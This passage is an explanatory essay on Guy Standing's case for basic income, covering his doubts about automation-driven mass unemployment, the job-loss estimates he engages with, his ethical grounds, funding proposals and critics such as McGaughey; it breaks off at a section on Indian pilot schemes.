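# Guy Standing on robots, jobs and the case for basic income

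## Basic income and the argument from automation

Guy Standing is a British labour economist and one of the best-known advocates of a basic income, a regular cash payment to every resident, regardless of need or employment. He worked for many years at the International Labour Organization, the United Nations labour agency, and directed a programme there. In 1986, while still at the agency, he helped to set up what is now the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), as he recalls in the interview *From forced labour to creative work*. In his book *The Precariat* (2011), he gave a name to the growing number of people who live on insecure work and volatile incomes, and in a later book, *Basic Income* (2017), he set out the case for the payment. He is now at SOAS University of London and still writes on the subject. *Recent Publications*, on his website, includes a November 2026 article, "Basic income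 as a right to shared wealth".

The case for basic income "does not rest on" the assumption that robots and AI will cause mass unemployment, Standing wrote in *UBI improves lives, enhances freedom and is a matter of social justice*, an essay for The Economist. Most people now meet the idea in news about artificial intelligence, where the argument is that if machines take the jobs, governments will have to pay people some other way. Standing has never dismissed that worry altogether, and how far he disagrees with people who base their case on it depends on what they are arguing for and what they assume.

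### What Standing means by basic income

Standing gives the fullest definition in *Basic Income as Common Dividends*, a 2019 report for John McDonnell, then the British Labour Party's finance spokesman. The payment is *basic*, meaning large enough to make a significant difference to someone on a low income but not enough for complete security. It comes in *cash*, because vouchers and food stamps take away the recipient's choice of what to buy. It is *regular*, probably monthly, and people know in advance that it will arrive. It goes to each *individual*, to men and women equally and whatever their household, with a smaller amount for every child under 16. It is *unconditional*, so nobody has to look for a job, show a record of contributions or account for the spending. It is also *non-withdrawable*, so the state does not take it back as a person's income or circumstances change.

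Standing avoids the word "universal" because British citizens living abroad would not receive the money and migrants might have to wait, perhaps until they had lived in the country legally for two years. Disabled people would get a supplement. He gave much the same definition in *The ethical and economic case for Basic Income* (2025), a lecture at Gresham College in London.

When somebody finds a few more hours of work, a means-tested benefit shrinks as the wages come in, while a basic income stays the same. The wages may still be taxed.

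Advocates disagree about how large the payment should be. *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, by the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt (2020), counts a payment as a basic income only if it covers a person's basic needs; anything smaller is a top-up to other income. Standing holds that the concept does not fix the amount, and that a government could start low and raise it. He cites research by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, which found that a lone parent working full-time on the minimum wage fell £70 a week short of a socially acceptable standard of living. He thinks even £50 a week would close much of that gap. But the argument from automation requires a basic income that can replace the wages of people who will never have a job again. A payment of £50 a week is too small to do that, though it can help someone who has a poor job.

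### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the automation argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Machines will do most of the tasks that people now do for pay.
2. New jobs will not replace the ones that disappear.
3. Wages are how most people get their income.
4. People who cannot find paid work should have an income all the same.
5. So income must reach them in some other way, and a basic income is that way.

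The first two premises are forecasts. The argument depends more on the second, because machines have taken over much human work before without leaving most people idle. The third describes the economy as it is. The fourth is a value judgement so widely shared that people who make the argument often leave it unsaid. The conclusion adds a much less obvious judgement, that a payment to everybody is a better answer than, for example, a decent benefit for the unemployed or a job guarantee (a state promise of paid work to anyone who wants it). Somebody could accept all four premises and still prefer one of those alternatives.

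Nieswandt reduces the argument to a forecast that most human work will become superfluous and a value judgement that society should support the people it no longer needs as workers. The World Economic Forum's *The Automation Argument for a basic income. Does it add up?* (2016) compares the predicted job market to a game of musical chairs, with too few jobs to go round. If jobs are that scarce, refusing income to people without work looks cynical.

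A current version of the argument relies less on compassion. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, a news item for BIEN, points out that wages also give customers money to spend. If automation cuts the wage bill, households spend less and businesses lose sales, even as the economy becomes able to produce more. On this reasoning, governments would need a basic income to maintain demand, regardless of what anyone thinks the jobless deserve. This replaces the value judgement in premise 4 with another forecast. Several heads of AI companies now favour some form of income support or shared ownership, and Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, attributes their interest partly to this worry about demand.

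### The lump of labour

Economists' standard reply to premise 2 is that it commits the lump of labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. They first made this charge against campaigners who hoped to cut unemployment by shortening the working day, and later against those who blamed unemployment on immigrants or machines. Advocates of shorter hours have protested that they never believed in a fixed amount of work. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) gives the textbook version of the reply, which is that demand for labour is not fixed, that losses in one industry can make room for growth in another, and that the number of jobs in the United States has grown along with the labour force since 1948.

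Nieswandt illustrates the mechanism with a shoe factory. A hundred workers on eight-hour shifts each stitch a shoe every 12 minutes, making 2,000 pairs a day in total. A new robot can stitch a shoe in six minutes, leaving six minutes of finishing for a worker to do while the robot starts on the next. With these robots, the owner could halve everyone's hours at the same pay and still make 2,000 pairs, sack fifty workers and still make 2,000, or keep all hundred on full shifts and make 4,000. The profit on each pair is the same whether fifty people make 2,000 pairs or a hundred make 4,000, so the last option earns twice as much as sacking half the workforce. Under competition, owners therefore use better machines to make more shoes, not to give workers more leisure, and ordinarily not to cut jobs.

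John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century 15 hours of work a week would be enough to meet people's absolute needs. In 1980 the French philosopher André Gorz worked out how rising productivity could shorten the working week to 20 hours by 2001. Neither happened, although productivity did rise. An hour of American work produces about five times what it did in 1947, according to figures Nieswandt cites, but most employees still report working 40 hours or more a week.

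The shoe factory example, however, assumes that people want the extra shoes and that every robot needs a person beside it. Nieswandt grants that in a saturated market the owner would sack the fifty workers. If the robots could also do the finishing, the owner could double output without the workers. A forecaster who expects AI to do the old jobs and most of the new ones that growth creates is not assuming a fixed amount of work, because the amount could grow quickly and still go to machines. The charge of fallacy therefore refutes the automation argument only when that argument assumes a fixed amount of work. Otherwise, the charge relies on the uncertain assumption that people will keep some advantage over machines.

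Economists used to make that bet with more confidence than many do now. Fortune (2026) reported in May that David George of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, had used the old charge of a lump of labour fallacy to dismiss the "AI job apocalypse". Two months later, Fortune (2026) reported, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, with large-scale job displacement among the risks. They did not predict mass unemployment, but they clearly did not think that charge had settled the question.

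### From 47% to 9%, and to a presidential campaign

Much of the argument's popularity goes back to the estimate in Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps a decade or two" away. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge, from official job descriptions, whether computer-controlled equipment could do every task in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from nine traits of an occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it requires, and applied the model to 702 occupations. An occupation counted as high risk if its estimated probability of computerisation was above 0.7.

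The model reproduced the researchers' own labels well when Frey and Osborne trained it on half of them and tested it on the rest. This shows that the judgements were consistent with one another, but no test of this kind could show whether they were right about the machines. Frey and Osborne were estimating what technology could do, and made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and looked only at the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, so their estimate excluded jobs that did not yet exist.

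People who repeated the number left out most of these cautions. An essay on the LSE's business blog describes the conclusion they drew from it, that "we face mass unemployment, so we need a basic income". Its author calls this theory dangerous and attributes it to several technology billionaires, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) soon produced a much lower estimate in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Frey and Osborne had assumed that machines would take over whole occupations. Arntz and colleagues kept Frey and Osborne's general approach but used an international survey of adults to look at the tasks that individual workers perform, which vary a good deal between people with the same job title. Even in occupations thought to be at high risk, many workers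 spent part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. The paper estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries, with Korea at 6% and Austria at 12%.

Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even the 9% as a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere. Opponents of basic income could use this research to answer the argument from automation. In The Week's *The overhyped fantasy of basic income vs. robots* (2016), James Pethokoukis compared the two figures and asked whether anybody would need the policy if robots were not really replacing workers on a large scale.

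The argument from automation reached a presidential race despite the lower estimate. Andrew Yang, a lawyer turned businessman who had never held elected office, decided in late 2017 to run because he believed the American government was not taking automation seriously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andrew Yang drops out of presidential race* (2020). According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Yang claimed that one in three American workers would lose their jobs to technology within 12 years, and proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month, funded by a value-added tax. Only citizens over 18 would have received it, whereas Standing's proposal includes children and settled migrants. Yang outlasted several far better-known politicians before withdrawing in February 2020.

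Both famous estimates, Frey and Osborne's 47% and the 9% of Arntz and colleagues, are now mainly of historical interest because they predate today's AI. Frey and Osborne treated creative and social intelligence as bottlenecks that computers were unlikely to overcome for a decade or two. They noted that chat programs still failed to convince judges that they were human, and they placed mathematicians among the safer occupations because the job involves developing new principles. Current systems hold fluent conversations and produce original mathematics. The task-based method of Arntz and colleagues is still the better approach, but the set of tasks that are hard for a machine has changed since 2016.

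### What a sceptic might be doubting

"Scepticism" about robots and basic income can refer to three different doubts, and people may hold one without the others.

The lump of labour and the 47% and 9% figures all concern whether mass unemployment will come. Nieswandt argues that it will not, because competitive markets expand production.

No forecast can settle whether the case for basic income depends on automation eliminating jobs, because that is a question about the reasons for basic income. Nieswandt rejects the automation argument but says that other arguments for basic income may be sound. Mureithi, in *AI, the Future of Work* (2026), distinguishes a payment that compensates people when AI takes their jobs from one that gives everybody a share in the wealth AI creates. The second kind of payment would make sense even in an economy with full employment.

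Automation might also harm workers without raising the unemployment rate, by lowering their pay, making their jobs less secure or shifting income towards whoever owns the machines. Arntz and colleagues doubted that automation would destroy large numbers of jobs, but they expected inequality to rise, with the least qualified workers hurt most. Luke Brotherdale-Smith, in *The Advancing Robots*, a 2019 commentary on Standing's report, remarks that the new jobs may include being a robot's assistant. In a recent forecast reported by Mureithi, Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, while a similar number of new ones may appear. Even if the number of jobs stays the same, a bank clerk who loses one of the old jobs may not have the skills for any of the new ones.

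## Why Standing does not rest the case on mass unemployment

Standing doubts the forecasts that robots will cause mass unemployment, and he argues that the case for basic income does not depend on them. If machines did put most people out of work, his doubts would prove wrong, but his other reasons for basic income would be just as strong. His doubts have softened over the years, but his second claim has hardly changed.

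### His doubts about the forecasts

In a 2015 essay for the technology website Singularity Hub, Standing called talk of the end of work "nonsense". He objects partly to how the word is used. He uses *labour* for paid employment, while *work* also covers care, housework, retraining and other things people do without pay. In his 2019 report for McDonnell, Standing cites an official estimate that the housework British people do, including looking after children and the elderly, was worth £1.24 trillion a year, or almost £19,000 per person. Machines could take over many jobs and still leave most of this unpaid work to be done. But unpaid work does not help someone who has lost a job pay the rent.

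His later statements are more careful. In a late 2016 essay for the World Economic Forum, *The precariat, populism and robots*, he called the evidence "mixed" on whether automation was about to displace labour on a huge scale. In a blog post from around the same time, *The Precariat: Why a Basic Income is Vital*, he wrote that robots "may not cause mass unemployment", although many in Silicon Valley predicted they would. By 2019 he was citing predictions from the Bank of England, the OECD and the McKinsey Global Institute that huge numbers of jobs would disappear within two decades, alongside the World Economic Forum's expectation that AI would increase the number of jobs. Standing saw reasons to be sceptical of "the more dire forecasts" but gave no estimate of his own.

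All of these remarks are about machines much weaker than today's, and some of his allies think such doubts are now out of date. Basic Income Canada Network's *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* agrees that the best case for the policy never depended on predicting that paid work would vanish, and that advocates were right to be cautious. Its author thought Andrew Yang was too early in using automation to justify the policy in the 2020 campaign. But the article adds that "caution is not denial", and that refusing to update eventually becomes hype in the opposite direction. That is a fair criticism of anyone who still repeats the "nonsense" of 2015, but it doesn't affect Standing's other claim, which the author shares.

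### What "does not rest on" means

People seldom quote the second half of Standing's sentence about robots and AI, which he wrote in The Economist after his 2017 book came out. In it he says that the case does not rest, either, on basic income being a more efficient way to relieve poverty than existing welfare systems, "although it would" be. So he can accept an argument for basic income without basing his case on it. The sentence is about which reasons the case rests on, and by itself it does not show what he expects machines to do.

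In the 2019 report, Standing describes his main justifications for basic income as "ethical or moral, not instrumental". An instrumental justification, such as the automation argument, supports the payment as a way to deal with some problem, so it weakens if the problem never arrives. Standing's ethical grounds are that everyone has a claim to a share of inherited wealth, that the payment would make people freer, and that it would give them basic security.

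The argument that everyone is owed a share of what earlier generations built applies equally at 4% and 40% unemployment. The arguments from freedom and security depend more on people's circumstances, because they assume that many people cannot afford to leave a bad employer or are afraid of losing their income. But people with jobs can also be in this position, and Standing thinks millions are.

He can also make the whole case without mentioning machines. The published outline of his Gresham College lecture, from March 2025, covers the ethical, economic and political arguments. In it Standing discusses rentier capitalism (his name for an economy in which more and more income goes to owners of property), the precariat, chronic uncertainty and the rise of far-right populism. He does not mention robots, AI or job losses there. The outline is only a page long, so the omission is limited evidence,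 but ChatGPT had been out for more than two years by then, and AI would have been an easy way to interest an audience.

### Worse jobs instead of no jobs

Standing does think that technology is hurting workers. In the World Economic Forum essay, he argues that it lets corporations redesign and relocate production and labour more easily, and has added to inequality and insecurity. He says those effects are what "deserve our immediate attention".

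A firm might employ someone to do a whole job in one place. Even if no machine can do that job, software might let the firm split it into tasks, send each task to whoever will do it for least, and check the results from a distance. Some tasks would go abroad, and others to contractors who are paid by the task and have no guaranteed hours. The employees who stay would have less bargaining power, because they know the firm could move their tasks too.

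Digital platforms are Standing's main example. He calls companies such as Uber labour brokers and says they take 20–30% of each transaction. In *The Precariat: Why a Basic Income is Vital*, Standing expected robots to push wages down and break up occupations. He expected this to move members of the "salariat", his word for people with stable salaried jobs, into a growing precariat of para-legals, para-medics and people with fractions of a job.

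Standing argues that the gains from automation go to whoever owns the machines. In 2019 he supported this with research by the International Monetary Fund, which concluded that automation is "good for growth and bad for equality" because robots raise output and lower wages. He also cited evidence that high-paying jobs are more exposed to automation than low-paying ones, roughly the reverse of what Arntz and colleagues expected.

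Technology can also give people more to do. *Heteromation*, a word coined by the informatics scholars Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, is the converse of automation. It moves tasks onto people, usually for little or no pay, while the owner of the system keeps the value. For example, a shopper who scans and bags groceries at a self-service till does part of what a cashier used to do. Standing is most interested in what he calls work-for-labour, the unpaid tasks that people have to do to get or keep paid employment. His example is the time an Uber driver spends maintaining the car, which he says official statistics leave out.

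The unemployment rate can fail to reflect all this. In an invented example, a firm has 100 workers who each earn £2,000 a month, and new software lets it cut its monthly wage bill from £200,000 to £180,000. It could dismiss ten people, or it could keep all 100 and cut everyone's pay by 10%, to £1,800. The workers as a group lose £20,000 a month either way, but unemployment rises by ten in the first case and does not rise in the second.

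Suppose the firm cuts monthly pay from £2,000 to £1,800, and its workers also have to do 16 hours of unpaid administration a month on top of their 160 paid hours. Their pay for each hour worked falls from £12.50 to about £10.23, a drop of 18%. The pay figures would show only the 10% cut in monthly pay, and the unemployment figures would not change.

The two cases also require different amounts of money. A basic income of £50 a week, the low starting figure Standing has mentioned, comes to about £217 a month. Ignoring the taxes needed to pay for it, that would slightly exceed the £200 each worker loses in the pay cut. The ten people who lost their jobs would have £217 in place of £2,000. They would need unemployment benefit as well, or a basic income around nine times as large.

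The example favours his position, because £20,000 taken from ten people does far more damage than £20,000 taken from a hundred. It also separates job losses from falling pay, though the two tend to happen together. People who lose their jobs compete for other jobs, which holds down the pay of people who are still employed. If machines reduce the demand for human labour, the result may be fewer jobs, lower pay or both, depending partly on how easily employers can cut wages. Someone who accepts Standing's account of falling pay has therefore accepted much of what the automation argument depends on.

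Standing's claim that robots will lower pay is also a forecast. He wrote that "wages will decline", and he hedged no more than the people in Silicon Valley he was correcting. His forecast is safer than theirs because it can come true without any rise in unemployment, and he could point to more than three decades of stagnant real wages in rich countries. But he blames that stagnation on several things, including globalisation and government policy, and his essays do not show how much of it is due to technology.

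### A precaution against being wrong

Standing calls the evidence mixed, but he still includes automation among the five justifications for basic income in the World Economic Forum essay. The first four are social justice, freedom, security and the environment, and the fifth is that basic income would be "a defensive strategy against the march of the robots". He concludes that the automation argument "should not be dismissed", and that basic income would be "a sensible precaution" against the possibility of mass displacement.

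Standing did not want to protect the jobs themselves. Many kinds of labour are unpleasant, and in the same essay he called it an "enticing prospect" that machines might take them over and leave people more time for other work, art and civic life. He worried more about attempts to preserve the old jobs. Donald Trump, then president-elect, was threatening to restrict outsourcing to lower-wage countries. Standing thought this would raise production costs and so speed up automation. He thought angry voters might then blame robots instead of foreigners, and politicians might tax robots heavily or ban them.

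In the 2019 report, robots are the sixth of eight "giants". Standing borrowed the image from William Beveridge, whose 1942 plan for the British welfare state named five giants, including Want and Disease. The other seven on Standing's list are inequality, insecurity, debt, stress, precarity, ecological extinction and right-wing populism. He says basic income would be "a form of preparatory insurance" against the robots, because a government could introduce it now and raise it if the dire predictions came true.

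The word "insurance" is a little odd here, because elsewhere in the report Standing argues that insurance cannot cope with the modern economy. He relies on the economists' distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. If one worker in 20 loses a job each year and then needs £6,000, a fund can cover this by collecting £300 a year from every worker. But if next year's figure could be either one in 20 or one in two, nobody can tell whether the fund should collect £300 or £3,000. Standing thinks people now face mostly uncertainty, and the effect of AI on jobs is especially hard to put odds on.

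A basic income goes to everybody, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the government does not have to predict how likely job losses are or who will suffer them, or work out afterwards whether a machine caused the loss. The payment system would also already be in place when people needed it. Standing makes a similar point about financial crises, in which he expects hastily made policies to be slow and inefficient.

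But this insurance would not automatically pay more if people lost their jobs. Parliament would have to vote to raise the £217 a month in the invented example to £2,000, and find the money when fewer people were paying tax on wages. Standing would fund the payment partly from levies on the income of asset owners, who would presumably be doing well, so the money might exist. Whether people who had lost their jobs, and with them the power to strike, could get it would depend on politics.

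Standing's position is mostly consistent. The threat from robots can support the case for basic income without being its foundation. Without that threat, four of the five justifications from 2016 remain, as do seven of the eight giants from 2019. Standing can also doubt a forecast of mass unemployment and still want to prepare for it, just as people buy fire insurance for houses that will probably not burn down.

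Standing's ethical grounds can support a payment that starts small and grows as a fund builds up, perhaps over many years. Mass unemployment would require a large payment quickly. So the forecast matters a great deal to how large a basic income should be and how soon a country should introduce it, even if the case for having one does not depend on it.

*The AI Pledge for Humanity*, which Standing signed in 2026, similarly states that basic income has long been a good idea "but AI makes it urgent". This is a stronger claim about timing than he made in his 2016 and 2019 texts, but the underlying case for basic income is the same.

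Standing has also discussed AI elsewhere. He was a guest on the podcast Extrapolate on 28 November 2025, and Knight (2026), in a news item for BIEN, links to a clip from the interview of him discussing basic income and AI. According to his website, his November 2026 article on shared wealth appeared in The Humanist Review of AI, a magazine published by Microsoft.

### Compensation for people nobody needs

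Some critics have a moral objection to the automation argument that would apply even if the forecast were right. They say it turns a right into compensation for people the economy no longer needs. The political philosopher Michael Sandel raised this objection at Davos in January 2017, where Standing was also due to speak about basic income, and Nieswandt has made a similar criticism. If people receive the money because they are superfluous, accepting it means accepting that description.

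Joanna Bryson, who teaches the governance of AI at the Hertie School in Berlin, puts it more harshly in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025). Bryson suggests that transhumanists and accelerationists (people who want technology to transform humanity, or to advance as fast as possible) often favour basic income because they think most people's endeavours are not worth much. On this view, giving people money is the most humane thing to do, and if keeping everyone alive became too expensive, "you can just cut off the spigot". Bryson offers this guess about their motives only as a possible explanation. The post's stronger argument, taken from testimony Bryson once gave to members of the British Parliament, is that a job provides security as well as money because other people come to depend on whoever does it. A payment from the state provides money but doesn't make anyone depend on the recipient.

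Standing agrees with much of this. He dislikes any system that makes people ask for help. In his essay for The Economist, he complains that welfare treats recipients as objects of charity or pity who must prove they are "deserving". In 2019 he suggested calling the payment a "common dividend", partly to make it harder for critics to describe it as money taken from people who work and given to people who do not.

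But he does not object to compensation as such. In the same essay in The Economist, he says that basic income would "compensate" the precariat, whom technological disruption, flexible labour markets and economic uncertainty have hit. In the 2019 report he wants those who have taken or been given common wealth to compensate everyone else for its loss. He disagrees with the automation argument about who is owed the money, and for what. Under his scheme a surgeon on a full salary would get the same basic income as a driver whose job has gone to a machine. That makes sense if both own a share of the same inheritance, but not if the payment is compensation for losing a job.

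Calling the payment a right does not entirely solve the problem of Bryson's spigot. Standing describes basic income as permanent, "subject only to change by parliamentary legislation", so a later parliament could take it away. The danger depends on what else people have to live on. If they get £50 a week on top of their wages, a cut would hurt, but employers would still need them and they could still go on strike. If they have no wages and no prospect of any, the government that sends the money has nearly complete power over them. Standing wants basic income to free people from that kind of power, but the danger is greatest in the future that the automation argument predicts.

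## Insecurity, rent and shared wealth as the stronger grounds

In the outline of his 2025 Gresham College lecture, Standing first gives three ethical grounds for basic income, which he calls common justice, freedom and basic security. He then argues that the old way of distributing income has "broken down irretrievably". This order makes sense because he thinks people would have a claim to a share of common wealth even if wages recovered.

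### Common justice

In his 2019 report, Standing argues that basic income is a matter of justice because everyone's wealth owes far more to earlier generations than to their own efforts. A software company's founders may work hard, but they also depend on mathematics, schools, courts and electricity grids that other people built. If it is acceptable for governments to let people inherit private fortunes they did nothing to earn, he says, social inheritance should be acceptable too, and everyone should get an equal dividend on what earlier generations left behind. He calls this the Painian Principle, after Thomas Paine, the eighteenth-century radical who argued that landowners owe the community a rent.

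The comparison with private inheritance has a weakness, because people who defend inheritance usually defend the giver's right to leave a house to whomever they like, and nobody has left the public a share of the house. The comparison works well against critics who object to "something for nothing" while living on inherited money. The argument is also stronger for land and minerals, which nobody made, than for a factory. Someone who agrees that the public has a claim might still prefer to receive it as hospitals and schools. Standing wants to keep public services too, but his reason for favouring cash, that it lets people choose, is an argument about freedom.

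### Freedom and basic security

Standing borrows the idea of *republican freedom*, which means being able to make decisions without needing permission from someone more powerful. A tenant whose landlord could evict her at any time, but never does, is not free in this sense, because she still has to keep the landlord happy. A basic income would make it easier to refuse a bad employer or leave an abusive partner. This is one reason he insists on paying individuals rather than households.

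A payment of £50 a week would not let many people quit a job that pays £400. Standing admits that a modest basic income would be only a step in the right direction. But he cites a 2018 survey in which a third of private renters had £23 a week left after rent, energy bills and food. An extra £50 would more than triple that, and might let someone turn down a shift or pay for a train to a job interview.

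His third ground is security, which he calls a public good because one person's security does not use up anyone else's. In The Economist, Standing cites psychologists who found that insecurity reduces "mental bandwidth", the attention people have left for making good decisions. He adds that secure people tend to be more altruistic, and in the 2025 outline he argues that without basic security more people will drift towards far-right populism. That last claim is the most speculative, because people may resent how society treats them for reasons that a monthly payment would not address.

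### Rentier capitalism and the precariat

A rentier makes money by owning something that other people need, such as land, shares or a patent. According to Standing, wages and profits each took a fairly constant share of national income for much of the twentieth century. Labour's share has shrunk since the 1980s. Private wealth in Britain grew from about three times the size of the national economy in 1970 to more than six times, while public wealth declined.

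Standing blames governments for much of this. They have cut taxes on profits, subsidised property owners and sold public assets. They also grant patents and copyrights, which are legal monopolies, often on ideas that grew out of publicly funded research. He therefore denies that rentier capitalism is a free market.

At the other end of this economy, Standing sees the precariat, a class whose members live on insecure work and are losing rights that other citizens take for granted. He notes that the Latin root of "precarious" means to obtain by prayer. A courier hoping for more hours and a claimant hoping an official will believe her are both asking for favours. The boundaries of this class are vague. Standing cites research by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, which found that nearly three-quarters of workers with steady jobs had unsteady incomes. But a government that pays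 everyone a basic income does not have to decide who belongs to the precariat.

As part of this diagnosis, Standing predicted in his 2016 World Economic Forum essay that real wages in rich countries would keep stagnating and that the precariat's real wages would keep falling. International Labour Organization figures he cites in 2019 fit the first part of that forecast. They show very slow real wage growth in the rich G20 countries, at 0.9% in 2016 and 0.4% in 2017.

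The early 2020s fit less well, at least in the United States. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues note in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that low-income workers' wages were rising rapidly during their 2020–2023 study. Those were nominal wages, and inflation was high, so their buying power rose less, if at all. None of these figures can test Standing's claims about the precariat in particular, because pay in insecure jobs can fall while the average rises. A lasting recovery in wages would weaken his economic diagnosis, but not the argument from inheritance.

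### The poverty trap and the precarity trap

Standing thinks means-tested benefits make insecurity worse by creating a *poverty trap*. He says British governments have accepted that people who move from benefits into the kind of job they are likely to get face an effective tax rate of over 80%. Someone who earns £100 therefore keeps less than £20, and some of that may go on the bus fare to work.

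In an invented example, a woman receives £120 a week in means-tested benefits and finds a part-time job that pays £100. At the 80% rate she loses £80 and ends up with £140. If her £120 were a basic income instead, and she paid tax at 30% on her wages, she would have £190. The job would make her £70 better off instead of £20.

But £120 a week is much more than the £50 that Standing has suggested as a start. If she got £50 as a basic income and £70 in means-tested benefits, she would lose the whole £70 when she started earning her £100 wage. She would then have £150, only £30 more than before she took the job. A small basic income would therefore reduce the poverty trap only a little. Standing would also keep housing benefit, which is means-tested. He acknowledges that Universal Credit, which the government designed to merge six older British benefits, has slightly reduced the poverty trap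 too.

He thinks Universal Credit has made the *precarity trap*, which comes from the time it takes to get benefits back, much worse. Suppose an employer offers the same woman four weeks' work at £200 a week, enough to end her claim. She earns £80 a week more than her £120 benefit, or £320 in total. Then the job ends and she has to apply again. When Standing was writing in 2019, new claimants officially waited five weeks for their first payment, so she would lose £600 in benefits. Taking the job would leave her £280 worse off. She could borrow from the government during the wait, but would have to repay the loan out of later benefits.

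Even a small basic income would help, because it would keep arriving during those five weeks. A government could also pay benefits faster, which would deal with much of the precarity trap but leave the poverty trap as it was.

### A fund, and how much it could pay

Standing would rather fund a basic income through a proposed Commons Permanent Fund than through a large rise in income tax. This national investment fund would collect levies from those who profit from common resources, including digital platforms, landowners, polluters, and owners of patents and copyrights. It would invest the money and pay everyone an equal social dividend. His main model is Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982.

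Some of these levies would raise very little. Suppose a platform handles £1 billion of transactions and keeps 25%, or £250 million. A 10% levy on that £250 million would raise £25 million, which is 50p a year for each of 50 million adults. If platforms handled a hundred times as much business, the levy would still pay each adult less than £1 a week.

A carbon levy is more promising. Standing cites research by the International Monetary Fund suggesting that a levy of about £50 a tonne could raise as much as 2% of GDP. In an economy of £2,000 billion that would be £40 billion, or £800 a year for each adult, about £15 a week. This is optimistic, because raising £40 billion at £50 a tonne means charging for 800 million tonnes, well above Britain's annual emissions. Revenue will also fall if the levy succeeds in cutting emissions.

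Paying 50 million adults £50 a week would cost £130 billion a year. Even the optimistic estimate of carbon levy revenue, £40 billion, would cover less than a third of that, and only if the government paid out the money as it came in. If the £40 billion went into a fund paying out 4% a year, each adult would get £32 in the first year instead of £800.

Alaska's fund was worth 113% of the state's GDP by 2018, and had earned nearly 10% a year. Standing says that anything similar would make a decent basic income affordable in Britain within a single Parliament. But a British fund of that relative size would hold about £2,260 billion. With £40 billion paid in each year, it would take about 30 years to build at a 4% return, or about 20 at 10%, even if it paid no dividends in the meantime.

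The tax system is another source of money. Standing cites Treasury figures showing that 209 of the main tax reliefs cost over £400 billion a year, although he accepts that a government could not easily recover all of it. He also mentions a proposal by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, to replace the tax-free personal allowance with a payment of £48 a week to everybody, which is almost exactly his starting figure. Most of the money would come from ordinary taxpayers, who would lose the allowance and get much of it back as cash. People who earn too little to use the allowance would gain the most. A small basic income looks affordable on this basis, but rentiers would pay for little of it.

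### Why not secure jobs?

If insecurity is the problem, governments could try to make jobs secure, as Ewan McGaughey, a legal scholar at King's College London, wants. In *Will Robots Automate Your Job Away?* (2018), he argues that unemployment is a policy choice and comes from laws that let people restrict the supply of capital to the job market. At the end of the Second World War, 42% of British workers had to leave the armed forces, munitions factories and other war work for civilian jobs, yet unemployment stayed between 1.2% and 2.7% from 1945 to 1971.

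In *Automation and the billionaires' dystopia*, a shorter version for a general audience, McGaughey calls for a right to work at fair wages, stronger unions, and votes for workers on who runs their company and how their pension money is used. People could use these powers to win a three-day weekend, just as unions once won them a two-day one. McGaughey calls basic income "a powerful idea" but worries that it could subsidise bad employers, as the Speenhamland system did when English parishes topped up low wages from the late eighteenth century.

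This is a serious challenge to Standing. A courier with guaranteed hours and protection against dismissal would probably be more secure than one with an extra £50 a week. The post-war example is less helpful if machines can also do the new jobs, but Standing's own case assumes that many jobs will remain.

Standing replies to a version of this idea in an appendix to the 2019 report, where he attacks the job guarantee. Officials would have to find or invent a huge number of jobs, and he expects most to be low-skilled work that advocates "would not dream of for themselves". Subsidised workers might also displace people who already do the same job. A council that used guaranteed workers to clean its parks, for example, might stop hiring ordinary cleaners.

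He also asks what would happen to people who refused a guaranteed job. If they lost their benefits, the guarantee would become *workfare*, which makes people work in return for state support. If they kept their benefits, the state would still need some way to support people without jobs. His main objection is that a job guarantee counts only paid labour as work. Somebody who looks after a sick parent would get nothing from the guarantee unless they took a paid job.

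Much of this does not apply to McGaughey, who puts more weight on investment and labour rights than on a state agency providing jobs. Elsewhere in the report, Standing says he expects labour law to fall short because wages have stagnated even in countries with much stronger unions than Britain's, and because legal protections often fail to reach the precariat. In 2018 the Low Pay Commission, which advises the British government, estimated that 580,000 workers were getting less than the minimum wage. Standing supports both unions and the minimum wage, and thinks people with a basic income would be less afraid to join a union or report their employer. On this view, his programme and McGaughey's would support each other.

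One of Standing's objections to a job guarantee could also apply to basic income. He asks what would stop wages from pushing up prices if everybody had a guaranteed job. But he recommends basic income partly because it would strengthen workers' bargaining power, which could push up wages too. McGaughey doubts that either policy would have this effect on prices, having found no correlation between unemployment and inflation in British and American figures.

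Standing and McGaughey disagree most deeply about what a job is. Standing describes having a job as being in "a position of subordination" and wants people to be able to refuse it, while McGaughey wants workers to have a vote on who their boss is.

### What people do when they get the money

In the economy Standing describes, it matters a good deal whether a basic income makes people work less, because hospitals still need nurses and the government still needs taxes on their wages. If machines did nearly all the work, this would hardly matter. He says the evidence shows that basic income increases work, and he relies heavily on pilots he helped to run in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh.

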